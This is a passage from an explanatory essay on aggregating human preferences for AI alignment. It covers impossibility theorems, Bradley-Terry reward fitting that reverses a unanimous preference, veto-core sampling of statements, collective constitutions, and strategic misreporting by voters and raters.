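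When prompts have three or more possible answers, Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem. Suppose the rule has to rank the answers to every prompt and may choose any combination of rankings. No rule based on samples can then meet all of these conditions with near certainty as the sample grows:

- The rule never chooses a result that everyone would want to change by swapping two answers to one prompt.
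- The order of two answers depends only on how people rank those two.
- If people aren't evenly split between two answers, the rule settles on one order.

The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs and treats each bloc as one voter. The third condition ensures that the rule gives a definite ranking once the sample is large enough, and the rule can't be a dictatorship because it treats everyone's answers alike. It would therefore be a voting rule of the kind that Arrow ruled out.

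A second theorem covers real models, which can't combine answers freely. Qiu calls an order of two answers "privileged" if any available result with the opposite order stays available when those two answers swap places. No rule can meet all the conditions if privileged orders form a cycle of three or more answers to some prompt. Without such a cycle, a rule exists for some restricted sets of results, but Qiu leaves open whether one exists for every set without a cycle.

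### One set of parameters for every prompt

A reward model can misrank responses even with unlimited data, because the same parameters have to score every response. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that fitting such a model can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. This holds for the Bradley-Terry objective and a wide family of others, even if each rater's own preferences also follow a weighted sum of the features.

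Suppose four responses differ in bluntness and in the quality of their sources. Every rater gives source quality a weight of 1. The 80% of raters who like bluntness give it a weight of 1, and the 20% who dislike it give it a weight of −1. The majority ranks the responses A, B, D, C and the minority ranks them D, C, B, A, so everyone prefers D to C.

| Response | Bluntness | Sources | Fitted reward |
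|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.78 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1.07 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

If raters compare all six pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry weights are about 0.71 for bluntness and −1.07 for sources. The model therefore scores D below C.

This happens because raters only report which response they prefer. A beats B by 80% to 20% and B beats C by the same margin, which suggests similar gaps in reward. But B is 3 points blunter than C and A is only 1 point blunter than B, so if sources had no weight, the reward gap between B and C would be three times the gap between A and B. A negative weight on sources shrinks the larger gap without changing the smaller one. D's unanimous win over C raises the weight only slightly, because their sources differ by just 0.01. The reversal disappears once that difference exceeds about 0.07.

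The error between C and D is tiny, but the wrong weight can cause larger errors on responses that nobody compared. For example, a response with a bluntness of 0 and a sources score of 1 would get −1.07, far below C, although everyone would prefer it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines the general proof, which uses six responses in two groups of three and relies on a pair of responses that barely differ but that every voter ranks the same way. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the failure to richer classes of reward model. The extension matters because the theorem of Ge and colleagues keeps the features fixed, while many developers train them along with the weights.

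Ge and colleagues prove that any rule for training these linear models can also reverse a unanimous preference if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair. So they designed a version of the Copeland rule that must respect unanimous preferences. It also follows the majority on every pair whenever the model can represent a ranking that does so.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead adds a separate correction to each response's score. A linear program requires the preferred response in every unanimous pair to score higher by a fixed margin. In the example, a small bonus for D would be enough. But a response that nobody has compared has no correction of its own, so the risk from a wrong weight on sources remains.

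A vote between finished models avoids the problem for the models on the ballot. If everyone prefers model X to model Y, Y can't win under plurality or Borda, because these rules use people's rankings of the models directly instead of fitting weights to features.

### Responses that nobody can list

A ballot can list a few finished models, but it can't list every text a model might write. Chooi and colleagues therefore use sampling to look for a statement in the proportional veto core, the set of alternatives that no group can block. They allow two kinds of query. A generative query draws a random statement from a fixed source, such as a language model. In a discriminative query, a person names the worst statement in a set or chooses between two.

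Their algorithm is simple:

1. Draw τ random statements.
2. Choose a random person and remove the remaining statement that this person likes least.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

The last remaining statement is in the core for the sampled people and statements, for the same reason that a policy is in the core if it survives when people take turns removing their worst policies. If the sample is large enough, that statement is also very likely to be in the core for the whole population, with a margin of ε.

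The proof uses

τ = (8/ε²) × log[(32/(ε²δ)) × log(32/(ε²δ))],

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. This number doesn't depend on how many people or possible statements there are, but it can be large. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 10,800. Nobody could pick the worst of 10,800 statements at a glance. Chooi and colleagues show that people can find it by comparing two statements at a time, but the whole procedure would then take about 58 million comparisons.

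No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Suppose half the people prefer one statement, half prefer another, and the source produces one of them slightly more often. Only the more common statement is in the core. Identifying it takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², just as it takes many tosses to tell which way a coin is slightly biased. If the two statements are equally common but slightly more people prefer one, the same bound applies to the number of questions.

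Generating a good statement is much easier than recognising it. For ε = 0.1, 30 random statements contain a core statement with 95% probability, but identifying it may take more queries.

In practice, much smaller samples worked well. Chooi and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 mini play 100 people with different backgrounds on each of six political topics. Each simulated person wrote a statement and ranked all 100 statements, but the voting rules used only 20 people and 20 statements. The researchers measured each chosen statement's critical ε, the smallest margin at which it was in the core for all 100 people and statements, with zero being the best possible result.

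One study compared two ways of arriving at a statement about abortion: a veto rule, in which all voters gradually eliminate their least-liked statements at the same rate, and language models that wrote a new statement.

| Method | Critical ε, varied population | Critical ε, conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
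| model given 20 statements and 20 people's rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| model given descriptions of 20 people | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The models did well with the varied population but much worse with conservatives, for whom three of the four did worse than a random statement. A developer who simply asks a model to write a compromise may therefore get one that suits the general public better than the people it affects.

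Among standard voting rules, Borda came closest to the veto rule on abortion in the varied population, scoring 0.0075. The Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses and which is based on head-to-head majorities, scored 0.0108. Plurality scored 0.0865, worse than a random statement. The rules came out in the same order on real ballots from PrefLib, a library of preference data. This is useful support because in the main experiment one model both wrote the statements and simulated the people who ranked them.

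The experiment chose one text on one topic, so it was still a single election. For a whole-policy vote, each generative query would have to return a complete policy. One way is to sample several written sets of rules and treat the model following a given set as one alternative.

### Behaviour or written rules?

Nobody can read a whole policy, so developers need another way to find out which policies people prefer. Alamdari and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. They assume this inference is accurate.

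For a chatbot with fixed prompts, even perfect observation of how a stakeholder would answer may not provide the information a whole-policy vote needs. The nurse and the cook from earlier disagree about both symptoms and recipes. If the nurse showed how she would answer every prompt, she would answer both kinds her way. She would give the same answers if recipes mattered four times as much to her as symptoms, instead of the reverse. Her answer to one prompt doesn't affect any other, so multiplying all her rewards at one prompt by a positive number leaves her best policy unchanged, and an observer can't tell from her answers which prompts she would give up.

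We can learn more from choices about the boiler, because turning it on now affects the next hour, so the tenant's and landlord's choices reflect trade-offs between states. A chatbot user's mistakes could also help, if people choose more carefully when more is at stake. But we would have to assume that carefulness depends on the stakes in the same way at every prompt. It seems simpler to ask the nurse whether she would rather get her way on symptoms or on recipes.

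Written rules are another option, because one rule can cover thousands of prompts. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's, using the website Polis. The researchers turned proposals with support across different opinion groups into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a constitution written by the AI company Anthropic, and did about as well in tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness.

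In 2025, OpenAI ran a related exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It asked over 1,000 people around the world to rank responses to value-laden prompts and compared their rankings with the document. The rankings mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed parts of the text in response to the disagreements. Participants judged individual answers, but OpenAI used their judgments to revise rules that apply to many prompts.

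Neither exercise was a whole-policy vote. On Polis, people vote on each statement separately, so the paradoxes of separate elections can arise for principles as they do for prompts. In the five-voter example, if A and B mean accepting and rejecting a principle, all three principles pass, although most people would rather reject all three. Voting on complete constitutions would avoid this, and because a constitution is a text, the sampling method of Chooi and colleagues could keep the ballot manageable.

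Halpern and colleagues point out that even with a complete constitution, someone still has to resolve conflicts between its principles. Voters might easily approve both "be honest" and "be kind", but the two can lead to different answers when a patient asks about a poor prognosis. Voters may also misjudge how a rule will work in practice. Before the vote, developers could show them sample conversations from a model that follows each constitution, including conversations where its principles conflict.

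### Making the problem smaller

According to Alamdari and colleagues, the exact methods also need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, states or actions. A chatbot that chose from ten listed responses to each of a million prompts would already have ten million state-action pairs.

One way to do this is to vote over mixtures of finished models. Suppose a developer has five models and sends each conversation to one of them at random. A policy is then a list of five probabilities, and everyone's expected return is linear in them. The set of mixtures is convex, so the argument for the occupancy polytope applies here too, and some mixture ranks at or above the 41st percentile for every person. This rank compares it only with other mixtures of the five, so someone who gets a low expected return from all five models will also get a low return from a highly ranked mixture.

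A single mixture of models can't favor one stakeholder on some kinds of prompts and another stakeholder on others, but the developer could sort prompts into 20 kinds and choose a separate mixture for each. The nurse could then get the model she prefers for symptoms, and the cook the one he prefers for recipes. There are about 95 trillion deterministic ways to assign the five models to the 20 kinds of prompts, but the linear program needs only 5 × 20 = 100 variables, compared with 1,458 in the warehouse simulation.

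Collecting the data would probably be harder than running the program. The developer needs each person's average reward for each of the 100 combinations, on a scale that is consistent for that person. Ten ratings per combination would mean 1,000 ratings from each person. Grouping people with similar answers would reduce the work, but it could hide a minority within a group. Whoever defines the 20 kinds also decides which trades are possible. If one kind covers all medical questions, a person who cares only about medication doses can't give up influence over other medical answers to gain influence over answers about doses.

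Sorting conversations by kind also assumes that each stays on a single topic. Like the one-step view of a chatbot, it works poorly for an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row.

### Would people report their preferences honestly?

Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that no reasonable rule over policies can prevent manipulation. This doesn't follow directly from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem applies when people can rank the alternatives in any order, and linear returns allow only some rankings of policies.

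The conjecture also depends on what counts as reasonable. Suppose a rule takes each person's favourite policy and averages the occupancy measures of these policies with equal weights. Each of n people controls 1/n of the average and can't affect the rest, so nobody gains by naming a false favourite. But this rule gives the nurse and the cook an expected return of only 1.25 each, when both could get 2 if each decided the prompts they care about most. A theorem for policies would have to exclude this rule, for example by requiring Pareto efficiency.

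The lie from the earlier Borda example would be easy to act out, although they argue that cheating would be difficult under inverse reinforcement learning because people would have to act out their false preferences. Person 3 wants BBA but pretends to care only about the third prompt, which raises the average number of wanted answers from 1.33 to 1.8. To act this out, Person 3 answers A to the third prompt and picks at random on the other two.

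If person 3 has to live with the answers they choose during the observation, acting falsely gives them an average of two wanted answers per round of three prompts instead of three. Afterwards, the better policy gives them 0.47 more wanted answers per round, so they gain overall if the policy stays in use for more than about 2.1 times as long as the observation lasted. A week of pretending could easily be worthwhile for a model that people use for a year. Paid raters have even less reason to be honest, because they usually judge answers for other people and lose nothing by choosing ones they dislike.

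Knowing which lie will work is harder, because Person 3 has to know what the other four people want and how the rule combines their preferences. With a million users, one person's lie would almost never change the result, so the more realistic threat is an organised group whose members all misreport in the same way.

The sampling algorithm for statements can also reward dishonesty. Suppose three statements are left, and voter 1 removes one before voter 2 does. Voter 1 ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and voter 2 ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. If voter 1 honestly removes *c*, voter 2 removes *a* and *b* wins. If voter 1 removes *b* instead, voter 2 removes *c* and *a* wins. But voter 1 has to know both voter 2's ranking and that voter 2 is next, which is hard when the algorithm picks voters at random.

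Vote budgets like those described earlier can limit exaggeration, but they don't stop a group from coordinating. Choosing voters at random protects better against coordination, because a group can't add extra members to the sample. An open website lets anyone take part, so an organised minority can cast far more than its share of the votes.
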